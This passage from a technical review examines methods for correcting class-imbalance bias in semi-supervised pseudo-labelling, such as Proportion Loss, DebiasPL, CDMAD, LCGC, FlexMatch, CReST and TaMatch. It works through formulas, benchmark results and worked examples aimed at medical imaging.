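A program can also leave the pseudo-labels alone and penalise the network when its average prediction departs from the target. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, published by Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues in March 2026, does this with a term called Proportion Loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = -\sum_{l} q_l \log \hat p_l$$

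Here $q_l$ is the share of class $l$ among the labelled images, and $\hat p_l$ is its average predicted probability in the current batch of unlabelled images. The loss is lowest when the two are equal for every class. Its slope with respect to $\hat p_l$ is $-q_l/\hat p_l$, which is, apart from the sign, the ratio that distribution alignment uses as a factor. In the skin lesion example, the slope would be $-2.5$ for dermatofibroma and $-0.875$ for mole, so the loss would push predictions more strongly towards dermatofibroma.

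Arazo and colleagues used the same term, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, with equal class shares as the target. Kim and colleagues tested it with an estimated target on imbalanced data, and it did slightly worse than ordinary alignment.

The newer part of Proportion Loss is how it handles chance variation between batches. With ten classes and a ratio of 100:1, the rarest class makes up 0.4% of the images, or fewer than two in a batch of 448. About one batch in six contains none, but a fixed target would still require the model to assign that class some probability in every batch. Akiba and colleagues therefore draw a new target at each step from a hypergeometric distribution, which describes the class counts in a random sample taken without replacement. If the draw contains no images of the rarest class, the loss doesn't push the model towards predicting that class in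 that step.

They tested the method on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. The accuracies, on a test set with equal classes, were:

| Method | 10:1, 2% labelled | 20:1, 4% labelled | 50:1, 10% labelled | 100:1, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.8% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| with DARP | 81.3% | 79.1% | 74.3% | 71.0% |
| with CReST and gradual alignment | 79.6% | 76.4% | **76.6%** | **73.0%** |
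| with Proportion Loss | **81.9%** | **80.4%** | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 85.5% | 83.4% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| with DARP | 87.5% | 85.3% | **81.5%** | **77.8%** |
| with CReST and gradual alignment | 86.3% | 83.9% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| with Proportion Loss | **88.1%** | **85.6%** | 81.2% | 77.1% |

Proportion Loss improved both base methods in every setting, but older methods beat it at imbalance ratios of 50:1 and 100:1. Akiba and colleagues emphasise its advantage when labels are scarce. But the number of labels and the imbalance rise together in these experiments, so the greater imbalance could also explain its weaker results. That explanation would be more worrying for medical use.

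They also measured the recall of the pseudo-labels for each class, which many studies omit. With Proportion Loss, recall for the rarest class was well above FixMatch's, while recall for the most common class stayed about the same. This is direct evidence that the correction reduces pseudo-label bias, at least on photographs, but they tested no medical images. They also used 5,000 labelled validation images to tune the strength of the loss and choose the final model, more than 13 times the roughly 370 images available for training in the 10:1 experiment.

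### Several findings on one chest X-ray

FixMatch assumes that each image belongs to exactly one class. Its probabilities add up to 1, so a confident pseudo-label for fluid around the lung leaves almost no probability for an enlarged heart on the same X-ray. FixMatch also cannot record that a patient has none of the findings. Ihler and colleagues suspect that the single-class assumption is why Zenk and colleagues saw no substantial gain on CheXpert.

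In their version, the network gives a separate probability for each of five findings. A probability above 0.95 produces a "present" label, and one below 0.05 produces an "absent" label. This creates a new problem, because radiologists' reports seldom mention absent findings. In one of the labelled sets, 813 X-rays had a definite "present" label for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and only 16 had an "absent" one. A model that learned only this ratio would assign every X-ray a probability of 0.98 and label them all "present", even though a larger share of the unlabelled X-rays don't show atelectasis.

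Without alignment, about 40% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and the classifier performed worse than the baseline trained only on labelled data. Ihler and colleagues then divided each prediction by the model's recent average prediction for that finding, without using the class shares in the labelled data. Pseudo-label accuracy rose above 90%, although it fell late in training.

The published formula probably leaves out a step. Taken literally, it gives a "present" label to any prediction above 95% of the finding's average, so a probability of 0.20 would be enough for a finding that averages 0.20. Such a loose rule seems unlikely to produce an accuracy above 90%. The accuracy figure also combines "present" and "absent" labels, so it does not show how many true cases of each finding the pseudo-labels identified.

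The experiments used 5,000 labelled X-rays, about 120,000 unlabelled ones and two training configurations. AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.800 with one configuration and from 0.783 to 0.803 with the other. The reported 2.6% gain is relative, equal to about two percentage points. The standard deviation across five labelled sets was one to two points, so the improvement is modest, though it appeared with both configurations.

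A further test used no additional X-rays and added pseudo-labels only where labels from the reports were uncertain or missing, which was roughly 18,000 labels across the 5,000 labelled images. This raised AUC to 0.794, so about 70% of the gain did not require the unlabelled archive.

### Where the target comes from

Most of these methods estimate the target distribution from the labelled images, so alignment is least reliable for rare classes, which need it most. If a random sample of 400 images contains 10 of one class, the estimated share of that class is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 4.6%. The alignment factor is proportional to the target, so its upper limit is also nearly four times its lower limit. For a class with 100 images in the sample, the upper limit is only about 1.4 times the lower one.

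This problem often does not show up in benchmarks. In the Proportion Loss experiments, the rarest class has only nine labelled images, but the researchers set the class sizes by formula and used the same proportions in the labelled and unlabelled sets, so the target was certain to be correct. If a hospital drew its labelled images at random, their class proportions might not match those of the unlabelled images.

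Kim and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong target distribution by keeping the class ratio of the labelled images at 100:1 and changing that of the unlabelled images. A baseline trained only on the labelled images had a balanced accuracy of 58.8%.

| Class ratio in the unlabelled images | ReMixMatch, target from labelled images | ReMixMatch, estimated target | ReMixMatch with DARP, estimated target |
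|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1 | 75.1% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Equal classes | 48.3% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| 100:1 in reverse order | 49.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% |

A moderately wrong target lowered performance by about two points. When the unlabelled set had equal numbers of each class, the target for the rarest class in the labelled set was 25 times too low, and the model did worse than the baseline. MixMatch, which does not align pseudo-labels to a target, also did poorly in this setting (41.5%), so the wrong target was not the only cause. Still, replacing only the target improved performance by almost 37 points, compared with 4.7 points from DARP's exact matching.

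To estimate the target, Kim and colleagues set aside ten labelled images per class and measured how often a helper classifier confuses each class with the others. They then worked backwards from its predictions on the unlabelled images. For two classes and definite predictions, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

where $r$ is the share of unlabelled images that the classifier calls diseased, $s$ its sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. If the true prevalence is 10%, $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 10%, then $r$ is 17% and the formula returns exactly 10%. But ten healthy images are too few to measure $f$. There is a 35% chance that none of them is a false positive, which would put the estimate at 21% even with the correct sensitivity. There is a 26% chance of two or more, which would make it negative. Kim and colleagues average the predicted probabilities instead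 of counting definite predictions, which should reduce these jumps. Their smallest class had only 15 labelled images, so the helper classifier had to learn it from the remaining five.

Overestimating a rare class usually does less damage than underestimating it. If the target distribution for AIROGS came from the labelled images, where glaucoma is nearly four times as common as in the unlabelled ones, more images would be pseudo-labelled as glaucoma, some correctly and some incorrectly. The four alignment methods in USB did poorly on TissueMNIST, which suggests that a large enough overestimate still does harm.

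The model's own predictions can also supply the target. *RDA* (Duan, Qi and colleagues, 2022) trains a second classifier to predict a class that the image does not belong to, and aligns each classifier with the reversed output of the other. The paper reports accuracy up to 52 percentage points higher than CoMatch's when the labelled and unlabelled data have different class shares. However, the reversal formula caps each class's target share at $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ classes. For the seven lesion types in HAM10000, the cap is about 17%, but 67% of the images show moles.

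Sanchez Aimar and colleagues instead estimate the unlabelled class shares from a running average of the pseudo-labels. Their method, ADELLO, uses this estimate as a target in the loss and gradually flattens the target towards equal shares. They found that the estimate was close to the true shares from early in training, even when the labelled and unlabelled sets differed. The estimate could still be biased if the classifier starts with very few labels, because the pseudo-labels come from the same model that the target is meant to correct. Lee and Kim switch alignment off when the unlabelled class distribution is unknown and rely on a correction that needs no target.

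## Subtracting the classifier's own preference for common classes

The correction that Lee and Kim use in place of alignment measures how strongly a classifier favours each class whatever the image shows, and removes that preference before assigning a pseudo-label. It extends logit adjustment, which Aditya Menon and colleagues introduced for fully labelled data. In the original form, the preference is the logarithm of the class prior $\pi$:

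$$g^*(x) = g(x) - \log \pi$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector of logits for image $x$. Subtracting the logarithm of the prior from each logit has the same effect as dividing the predicted probability by the prior and renormalising, so no class starts with an advantage.

### The two-class example without its prior

In the first round of the two-class example, with 9,000 healthy and 1,000 diseased images, a disease label needs a likelihood ratio of 171 and a healthy label one of about 2.1. Subtracting the log prior cancels the 9:1 odds, and both labels then need a ratio of 19. The program can also subtract only part of the log prior. The expected results are:

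| Share of the log prior subtracted | Diseased, labelled diseased | Diseased, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled diseased | Healthy, labelled healthy | Precision of disease labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 85 | 2 | 6,610 | 97% |
| Half | 154 | 27 | 11 | 4,777 | 93% |
| All | 318 | 7 | 60 | 2,865 | 84% |

The full correction gives the same numbers as distribution alignment with a target of equal class shares, because this classifier's average prediction happens to equal the prior.

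A corrected probability of 0.95 no longer means that 95% of such labels are right. Disease is still rare, so an image that only just reaches the threshold for a disease label has a true disease probability of 68%. The program also accepts fewer pseudo-labels, about 3,250 instead of 6,755. But the drift practically stops. With FixMatch's weighting of labelled and pseudo-labelled images, the classifier would start the next round with a healthy-to-diseased ratio of about 8.6:1, compared with 15:1 without the correction.

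This correction requires an estimate of the classifier's prior. Class counts in the labelled set can provide one, but they don't reflect what the classifier has learned from its pseudo-labels. DebiasPL and CDMAD instead measure the prior from the network's output.

### A running average of predictions

Wang and colleagues, who traced much of the skew in balanced data to look-alike classes, published DebiasPL in 2022. It keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the predicted probabilities on unlabelled images and subtracts its logarithm:

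$$\tilde f_i = f(\alpha(x_i)) - \lambda \log \hat p, \qquad \hat p_{\text{new}} = m\,\hat p_{\text{old}} + (1-m)\,\bar p$$

$f(\alpha(x_i))$ is the vector of logits for the lightly altered copy, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the current batch, and $m$ sets how slowly the running average changes. The strength $\lambda$ is 0.5 in their experiments, as in the middle row of the table above. The published pseudocode averages already corrected predictions, which makes the correction milder than in the formula.

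Wang and colleagues justify the subtraction with causal reasoning. The ideal reference would be the model's response over all training images, but recomputing it at every step would take too long, so they use the running average instead. They also argue that class counts are a poor guide to bias, because more images of a class don't always make a model favour it more, and because the bias changes during training.

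DebiasPL's second part changes the loss on the strongly altered copy, whose logits are $z$. It replaces the usual cross-entropy for a pseudo-label $\hat y$ with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{\hat y}-\Delta_{\hat y}}}{e^{z_{\hat y}-\Delta_{\hat y}} + \sum_{k\neq \hat y} e^{z_k-\Delta_k}}, \qquad \Delta_j = \lambda \log\frac{1}{\hat p_j}$$

The margin $\Delta_j$ is large for classes that the model rarely predicts. Suppose the average prediction is 90% healthy and 10% diseased, and the two logits for an image are equal. Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.69 for either label. With the margins, the loss is 1.39 for a disease label and 0.29 for a healthy one. So the network has to separate diseased images from healthy ones more clearly before the loss becomes small.

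Most of the measured benefit came from the subtraction. On balanced CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, it raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and the margins added another 1.3 points. On an imbalanced version with a 100:1 class ratio and 30% of the images labelled, the subtraction raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.6%, and the margins raised it to 80.6%.

An experiment without human labels shows more clearly the harm biased labels can do. Wang and colleagues took CLIP's confident predictions on ImageNet as the labelled set and trained FixMatch on them. Accuracy was 55.7%, lower than the 59.6% of CLIP alone. With DebiasPL, it was 68.3%. Their largest reported gain, 26 points on ImageNet with 0.2% of the labels, is less informative because it came partly from using CLIP as a second source of pseudo-labels. Without CLIP, the gain was at most 8.7 points, part of which came from longer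 training and extra altered copies of the images.

A running average of the classifier's predictions can understate its preference for common classes. In the uncorrected second round of the two-class example, the classifier's prior is 97:1, but its average disease probability is 2.4%, a ratio of about 41:1. Subtracting the full logarithm of this average therefore removes only part of the mistaken prior. It gives about 180 correct disease labels, compared with 3 without correction and 318 if the program subtracted the classifier's actual prior. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives only about 33.

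### Reading the preference from a blank image

Lee and Kim try to measure that prior directly. Their method, CDMAD, passes an image $\mathcal{I}$ of a single colour, normally white, through the network and subtracts the resulting logits:

$$g^*(\alpha(u_b)) = g(\alpha(u_b)) - g(\mathcal{I})$$

If the blank image contains nothing that the network associates with a class, the logits for that image reflect only the network's general preference. Suppose a skin lesion classifier gives a white image 80% for mole, 16% for melanoma and 4% for dermatofibroma. Subtracting the white image's logits from those of a real photograph changes the photograph's predictions from 50%, 20% and 30% to 7% mole, 13% melanoma and 80% dermatofibroma. Distribution alignment, with the same average prediction and a 70:20:10 target, raised dermatofibroma only to 52%.

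CDMAD also drops the confidence threshold, keeps the pseudo-labels as probabilities, and repeats the subtraction on test images. Lee and Kim removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10, with a 100:1 class ratio in the labelled set and equal classes in the unlabelled set. Full CDMAD on top of FixMatch had a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, which fell to 78.2% without the subtraction during training and to 84.9% without it at test time. Restoring the 0.95 threshold lowered accuracy by less than a point. Subtracting only at test time evidently can't fully undo the damage from training on biased pseudo-labels.

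Lee and Kim prove that the subtraction at test time minimises the balanced error, provided that the network has learned the true probabilities for the whole population and that the blank image is independent of the class. In the two-class example, fully correcting the final predictions raises balanced accuracy from 72% to 84%, but it lowers the precision of disease predictions from 74% to 37% because many more healthy people get a positive result. A screening programme might accept this. A clinic that needs realistic disease probabilities should apply the correction only to the pseudo-labels, so that the final predictions still reflect the disease's prevalence.

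CDMAD's advantage over ordinary logit adjustment is greatest when the labelled and unlabelled sets have different class distributions. Lee and Kim tested SAW, which weights classes by their pseudo-label counts, in combination with ReMixMatch. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5% when the common classes in the labelled set were the rare ones in the unlabelled set. Adjusting the finished classifier by the labelled class shares reduced this to 50.2%, whereas CDMAD reached 81.7%. When the unlabelled set had a 50:1 imbalance and the same classes were common in both sets, the same adjustment improved SAW from 80.6% to 84.8%. Adjusting by the labelled class shares can therefore improve accuracy or sharply reduce it, depending on the unlabelled class distribution, which hospitals seldom know.

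The gain from CDMAD also depends on the training set-up. Lee and Kim added it to FreeMatch, a relative of FixMatch with adaptive thresholds, and balanced accuracy rose from 75.4% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 ratio in both sets. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same combination at the same ratio, accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 69.9%. With FlexMatch, they found a gain of less than one point. When they replaced the usual convolutional network with TinyViT, a small vision transformer, CDMAD improved FixMatch from 45.5% to 48.7%, compared with 71.5% to 83.6% for the convolutional network. These transformer experiments are weak evidence because accuracy was low throughout, but they are relevant because many large pathology encoders are also transformers.

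### Whether the colour matters

Lee and Kim acknowledged that using a solid colour lacked a firm theoretical basis. Xing, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LCGC*, tried to supply one and concluded that black is the best choice. They start from integrated gradients, a technique for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. It follows a straight path from a baseline image to the real one and adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

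$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x) = f(x) - f(\mathcal{I})$$

The right-hand side has the same form as CDMAD's subtraction. Xing and colleagues infer that training on the corrected pseudo-labels directs the network towards features that distinguish the classes. They choose a black image because it is the usual baseline for integrated gradients.

That last step is a convention that the mathematics doesn't require. The equation holds for any baseline, and the derivation doesn't depend on the image being black. The derivation also replaces a difference between probabilities with a difference between logits without justification.

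The LCGC method itself takes an unusual route. It compares two gradients, which are directions for changing the network: $G_b$, from the ordinary loss on unlabelled images, and $G_d$, from a loss that brings corrected and uncorrected predictions closer together. Where they conflict, LCGC changes the update to

$$G = G_b + \lambda\,\frac{G_d \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_d\rVert^2}\,G_d$$

The dot product is negative in a conflict, so the added term pushes the network further from the correction. By design, this makes the classifier more biased, and the method relies on subtracting the black image's logits at test time to remove that bias. An error in the bias measured from the black image could therefore do more harm than it would in CDMAD.

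On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 ratio in the labelled set, the balanced accuracies with FixMatch were:

| Method | Unlabelled ratio 100:1 | Unlabelled classes equal | Unlabelled ratio 150:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.5% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| with DARP and a retrained final layer | 82.4% | 87.0% | 80.7% |
| with CDMAD | 83.6% | 87.5% | 82.3% |
| with LCGC | 84.9% | 88.2% | 84.0% |

DebiasPL reached 80.6% in the first setting. With FixMatch, LCGC's improvement over CDMAD is small but fairly consistent, and with ReMixMatch it is mostly under half a point. These comparisons can't show that a black image works better than a white one, because LCGC changes the training rule as well as the colour.

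Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on LCGC, later published a proof that the colour doesn't matter under certain conditions. They consider a network with two layers, in which the first has no constant term and a normalisation layer follows it. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their spread, then applies learned weights and adds a learned constant $b$ for each class. If the mean comes from the blank image itself, subtracting it leaves zero for any shade from black to white:

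$$h(\mathcal{I}) = b, \qquad \pi_\theta(\mathcal{I}) = \text{Softmax}(b)$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. A second theorem shows that if training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy over the whole population, $\text{Softmax}(b)$ equals the class probabilities for an image whose normalised features are all zero. Cheng and colleagues interpret these probabilities as the class prior. In their experiment on imbalanced CIFAR-10, the output for a blank image closely followed the class distribution, and the match disappeared when they removed the constant terms.

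However, a zero normalised feature describes an average image, and the class probabilities for an average image may differ from the class shares in the dataset. The two-class example satisfies the theorem's assumptions if the network's only feature is the damage score. The average score is 0.2, and an image with that score has a 2.2% probability of disease, although the prevalence is 10%. Subtracting this reading would overcorrect. The program would correctly label 628 diseased images but also label 425 healthy ones as diseased, reducing the precision of disease labels to 60%. With equal class sizes, the average score is 1 and the reading is exactly 50%, so a test on balanced data can't reveal the problem.

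The proof's treatment of the mean is also restrictive. When networks with batch normalisation make predictions on new images, they usually subtract averages stored from the training images, so a blank image does not necessarily give zero and its shade can affect the result. The proof does not cover red, green and blue images.

The two claims conflict only in their wording. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, black and white give identical logits, so black can't be uniquely best. But Xing and colleagues prove no advantage for black that this result could contradict. In real networks, which don't meet the assumptions exactly, the choice is a matter for experiment. Two sets of results on CIFAR-10, with a 100:1 ratio in both the labelled and unlabelled data, give these balanced accuracies:

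| Input in place of a real image | Lee and Kim | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Grey | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| Black | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Red | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Green | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| Blue | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| Random noise | 78.4% to 82.5% | 77.7% |

The columns come from different methods. Cheng and colleagues also use the blank-image output to decide how many labelled images of each class to leave out. A white image did best in the first column and a black one in the second, but the differences between them are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about half a point, so neither has a clear advantage. Random noise was clearly worse in both columns.

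### Blank images in medicine

None of the experiments described so far used medical images. The DebiasPL and CDMAD results come from everyday photographs, though some of DebiasPL's CLIP tests used satellite images and handwritten digits. Xing and colleagues also included photographs of house numbers, and Cheng and colleagues used handwritten digits to illustrate their theory.

The closest medical evidence, Ihler and colleagues' correction for chest X-rays, supports the running average. Their correction is essentially DebiasPL's subtraction at full strength, applied to one finding at a time, and it improved both the pseudo-labels and the final classifier. This result doesn't apply to blank images, which raise a separate problem.

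A plain white or black square rarely belongs to any class in everyday photographs, but it often has a meaning in medical images. PathMNIST has a class for background, which is mostly empty glass and looks nearly white. If the network gives a white image a 99% probability of being background, CDMAD treats that justified confidence as bias. After the subtraction, a real background patch with the same logits would have a probability of 11% for each of the nine classes. Black can also be a problem, since it surrounds the visible area in many retinal photographs, and an ultrasound frame can be almost entirely black when the probe has poor contact with the skin. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark and fluid looks pale, so a network could associate either shade with a disease.

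Because colour might carry information about the class, Lee and Kim tested an input outside the normal range of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, its results were within 0.4 points of those for white. But after the usual rescaling, white had values of about 2.1 and the new input had 3, so the new input was effectively a brighter white. A network trained on tissue slides might well still treat it as empty glass. Comparing black, white and grey inputs is a simple safeguard. If their class probabilities clearly differ, at least one of them reflects more than the classifier's general preference.

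Even a perfect blank image gives only one estimate of the classifier's preference for the whole dataset, but that preference can vary from image to image. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 30% of one hospital's patients have the disease but only 3% of the other's. A network that recognises the hospital, as pathology encoders readily do, can learn a separate prior for each. Subtracting the overall prior of 16.5% would leave a preference of about 2:1 for disease at the first hospital and 6:1 for health at the second. A running average over both hospitals has the same limitation. Separate averages would avoid it if each hospital has enough images to estimate them.

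Subtracting a prior also doesn't help with classes that overlap. In the earlier example with three equally common tissue types, type B lies between the other two and gets no pseudo-labels. A calibrated classifier's average prediction is one third for each type, so DebiasPL's subtraction changes nothing. Correcting with a blank image, as CDMAD does, could make matters worse. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, the classifier would give the blank image an 86% probability of being type B, because B is closest to the average image, and CDMAD would then penalise B as if it were a majority class. The same error could affect intermediate grades of disease, such as pre-plus disease in premature infants.

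## Selecting, weighting and reviewing pseudo-labels

Tissue type B gets no pseudo-labels at a threshold of 0.95 but would get some at a lower one. If the program accepted every image for which B is the most probable type, 69% of type B images would get the correct label, but 31% of all B pseudo-labels would be wrong. Most methods that select or weight pseudo-labels make a similar trade-off, in which a neglected class gets more labels but more of them are wrong.

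### A threshold for each class

To set FlexMatch's threshold for each class, the program counts the unlabelled images $\sigma_t(c)$ that the model assigns to class $c$ with a probability above the fixed threshold $\tau$, as Cheng and colleagues describe. It then scales the threshold by that count, relative to the largest one:

$$T_t(c) = \frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma_t(c')}\;\tau$$

FreeMatch, a later method, uses averages instead of counts. It replaces $\tau$ with a running average of the model's confidence in its top class, and multiplies it by the average predicted probability of class $c$, again divided by the largest such average across classes.

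The two-class example, with 9,000 healthy and 1,000 diseased images and a perfectly calibrated classifier, shows the cost of lowering the threshold for disease labels only:

| Threshold for disease labels | Correct disease labels | Wrong disease labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.80 | 214 | 24 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 301 | 52 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 461 | 161 | 74% |

FlexMatch would give the result in the bottom row. The classifier has 60 confident disease predictions and 6,695 confident healthy ones, so the disease threshold falls below 0.01, and every image the classifier rates as more likely diseased than healthy gets a disease label. The ratio of healthy to disease labels becomes about 11:1, close to the true 9:1. But a quarter of the disease labels are wrong, and 85 diseased images still enter training as healthy because the healthy threshold hasn't moved. Someone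 who checked only the class shares would miss both problems and conclude that the bias had gone. FreeMatch would give healthy labels to slightly more diseased images, 116 instead of 85, because it would set the healthy threshold at the classifier's average confidence, 0.93.

Subtracting the full log prior, as in logit adjustment, is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.68 for disease and 0.994 for healthy. This finds fewer diseased images than FlexMatch (318 instead of 461) but labels only 7 diseased images healthy. A stricter threshold for the common class therefore matters as much as a looser one for the rare class, and neither FlexMatch nor FreeMatch provides the stricter one.

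Both methods treat a shortage of confident predictions as a sign that a class is hard to learn, but in a clinical archive the class may simply be rare. Their interpretation is reasonable when all classes are the same size, which Cheng and colleagues say both methods implicitly assume.

Experimental results differ on how much this matters. On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 class ratio, Cheng and colleagues list a balanced accuracy of 71.5% for FixMatch, 67.7% for FlexMatch and 65.7% for FreeMatch. They ran FlexMatch and FreeMatch themselves but apparently took the FixMatch figure from earlier work, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. Wang, Yin and Li found FreeMatch better than FixMatch in all four of their imbalanced settings, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. In the hospital-style comparison by Huang and colleagues, FlexMatch clearly outperformed FixMatch only on the two tissue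 datasets.

Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, changing only the thresholds for rarer classes, which they fixed either high or low. When those classes were also rare in the unlabelled set, the low thresholds reduced accuracy from 84.7% to 79.0%. When they were common there, the drop was less than one point. This fits the table above, since a low threshold produces more false alarms when there are more images of other classes.

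### Admitting more images from rare classes

CReST, which Wei and colleagues published in 2021, works in rounds called generations. In each one it trains a method such as FixMatch from start to finish, labels the whole unlabelled set, and adds some of those images to the labelled set for the next generation. From the images predicted as class $l$, it takes the most confident share

$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

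Classes are ordered from largest to smallest, $N_l$ is the number of labelled images in class $l$, $L$ is the number of classes, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly selection favours rare classes. CReST keeps every image predicted as the rarest class. If the largest class has 100 times as many labelled images as the smallest and $\alpha = 0.5$, it keeps one in ten of the images predicted as the most common class.

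Because the formula uses each class's frequency rank, it can give similar rates to classes of very different sizes. Melanoma is the second most common of the seven classes in HAM10000, so its rate depends on the size of the second rarest class, vascular lesions, which has 142 images. With $\alpha = 0.5$, CReST would keep 13% of the predicted moles and 15% of the predicted melanomas, although the dataset has six times as many moles as melanomas.

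Wei and colleagues justify the method by the high precision of rare-class predictions, but the 97.7% precision in their FixMatch experiment was measured on a balanced test set. The unlabelled set had only about 45 images of the rarest class among roughly 11,000. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, FixMatch would correctly label about four of those 45 and wrongly give the rare-class label to two or three other images, a precision of about 60%. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two false alarms on the test set.

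In the two-class example, CReST would add all 622 disease predictions to the training set, of which 74% are correct. With $\alpha = 1$ it would add only the most confident ninth of the healthy predictions, 1,042 images, of which about one would be diseased. This nearly eliminates the worst error of the fixed threshold, diseased images that enter training as healthy. But the next generation would train on a set with a healthy-to-diseased ratio of 1.8:1, including the 100 expert-labelled images. A classifier that adopted this ratio as its prior would label 761 diseased images and 885 healthy ones as diseased, and precision would fall to 46%. With $\alpha = 1/3$ the ratio would be about 7:1 and precision would fall only to 71%.

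To avoid this kind of overbalancing, Wei and colleagues flatten the target gradually in their version of CReST with distribution alignment. They warn that a flat target in the early generations would make the model assign too many images to rare classes and lower the precision that CReST relies on. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images labelled, CReST raised FixMatch's accuracy from 79.4% to 83.8% at a 50:1 ratio and from 59.7% to 64.1% at 200:1. Gradual alignment brought these figures to 84.2% and 67.7%. It also reduced the number of generations, each a complete training run, from 15 to 6.

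SC-SSL, the method of Tian and colleagues, keeps the riskiest pseudo-labels away from its output classifier, which makes the final diagnosis. It attaches three classifiers to one network: the original FixMatch classifier, the output classifier, and an "expansive" classifier with low thresholds for the rarer half of the classes. All three train the shared part of the network, which turns images into features. When the class imbalance is 100:1 in both the labelled and unlabelled sets, the threshold for the rarer classes starts at 0.75 in the expansive classifier and 0.95 in the output classifier. When the order of classes by frequency is reversed in the unlabelled set, the thresholds start at 0.35 and 0.75 respectively.

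To show what determines the number of pseudo-labels, Tian and colleagues analyse two classes with normally distributed scores. If the common class has share $\gamma$, the probability that an image gets the rare label is

$$P = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-t}{\sigma_r}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+t}{\sigma_c}\right), \qquad t = \frac{\ln\big(\rho/(1-\rho)\big)}{\beta} - \Delta p$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m$ is half the distance between the two class means, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the rare and the common class. An image gets the rare label if its score is more than $t$ past the midpoint between the means, towards the rare class. The distance $t$ depends on the threshold $\rho$, on how steeply confidence rises with the score ($\beta$), and on a shift in favour of the rare class ($\Delta p$). The left-hand term gives the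 correct rare labels and the right-hand term gives the wrong ones. In the two-class example ($\gamma = 0.9$, means 2 apart, $\beta = 2$, no shift), a threshold of 0.95 gives 318 correct disease labels and 60 wrong ones, the same counts as full logit adjustment. SC-SSL's starting threshold for a 9:1 ratio is 0.86, which gives 537 correct labels and 254 wrong ones, a precision of 68%.

Tian and colleagues accept such noise because of a theoretical result about self-training. If each class forms a well-connected group of images, the classifier's error is at most $\frac{2c}{c-3}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of images whose predicted class changes when they are altered, and $c$, which must exceed 3, describes how far a correct label can spread to neighbouring images. If 5% of images are unstable, the bound is 40% with $c = 4$ and 20% with $c = 6$. The condition that classes are well connected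 is a form of the cluster assumption, so the result offers little reassurance about graded diagnoses or look-alike tissues.

At test time, SC-SSL drops the constant that the output classifier adds to each class's logit. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues' proof, these constants equal the logits the model would give a blank image, so dropping them is equivalent to CDMAD's correction but doesn't require the image. On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 ratio, SC-SSL reached 86.5%, compared with 76.5% for FixMatch, 83.3% for CDMAD and 84.6% for the best earlier combination of methods tested. When Tian and colleagues gave the unlabelled set irregular class shares, which are probably closer to those of a hospital archive, SC-SSL's lead over the next best method ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

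### Weighting labels and dropping images

A program can also accept the same pseudo-labels but change how much each one counts in training. TaMatch, the method that Wang, Yin and Li built on their simulation of drift, first rescales predictions by distribution alignment. It then multiplies the loss on each accepted image by a weight, which is the target share of the pseudo-label's class divided by the model's average prediction for that class. In the earlier skin lesion example, the weights would be 0.875 for mole, 1.25 for melanoma and 2.5 for dermatofibroma, so each dermatofibroma label would count almost three times as much as a mole label, whether or not it was correct.

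To prevent extreme weights, TaMatch restricts them to the range

$$\left[\,1,\;\; 1 + \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{model}} \,\|\, p^{\text{target}})}{\mathcal{H}(p^{\text{model}})/C}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. In the skin lesion example, the upper limit is 1.17. Melanoma and dermatofibroma both get that weight, and the weight for mole rises back to 1. The restriction makes the method much safer but much weaker. It also prevents TaMatch from reducing the weight of a common class below 1, although this was one of the paper's aims.

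The measured benefit of the weights is correspondingly small. On balanced CIFAR-100 with two labels per class, TaMatch had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 22.4% without the weights and 29.6% for FixMatch. With four labels per class, the weights changed the error rate by 0.15 points. On CIFAR-10 at 150:1 with the smaller labelled set, removing the limits raised the error from 32.1% to 35.4%. FixMatch's error was 34.6%, so large weights on rare classes can evidently do more harm than no weights.

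When the class shares are unknown, TaMatch starts with a target that gives every class an equal share and gradually moves it towards the model's average prediction. By the end of training, little of the equal target remains. If the model still underpredicts a rare class at that point, the target for that class is also too low, and the correction weakens.

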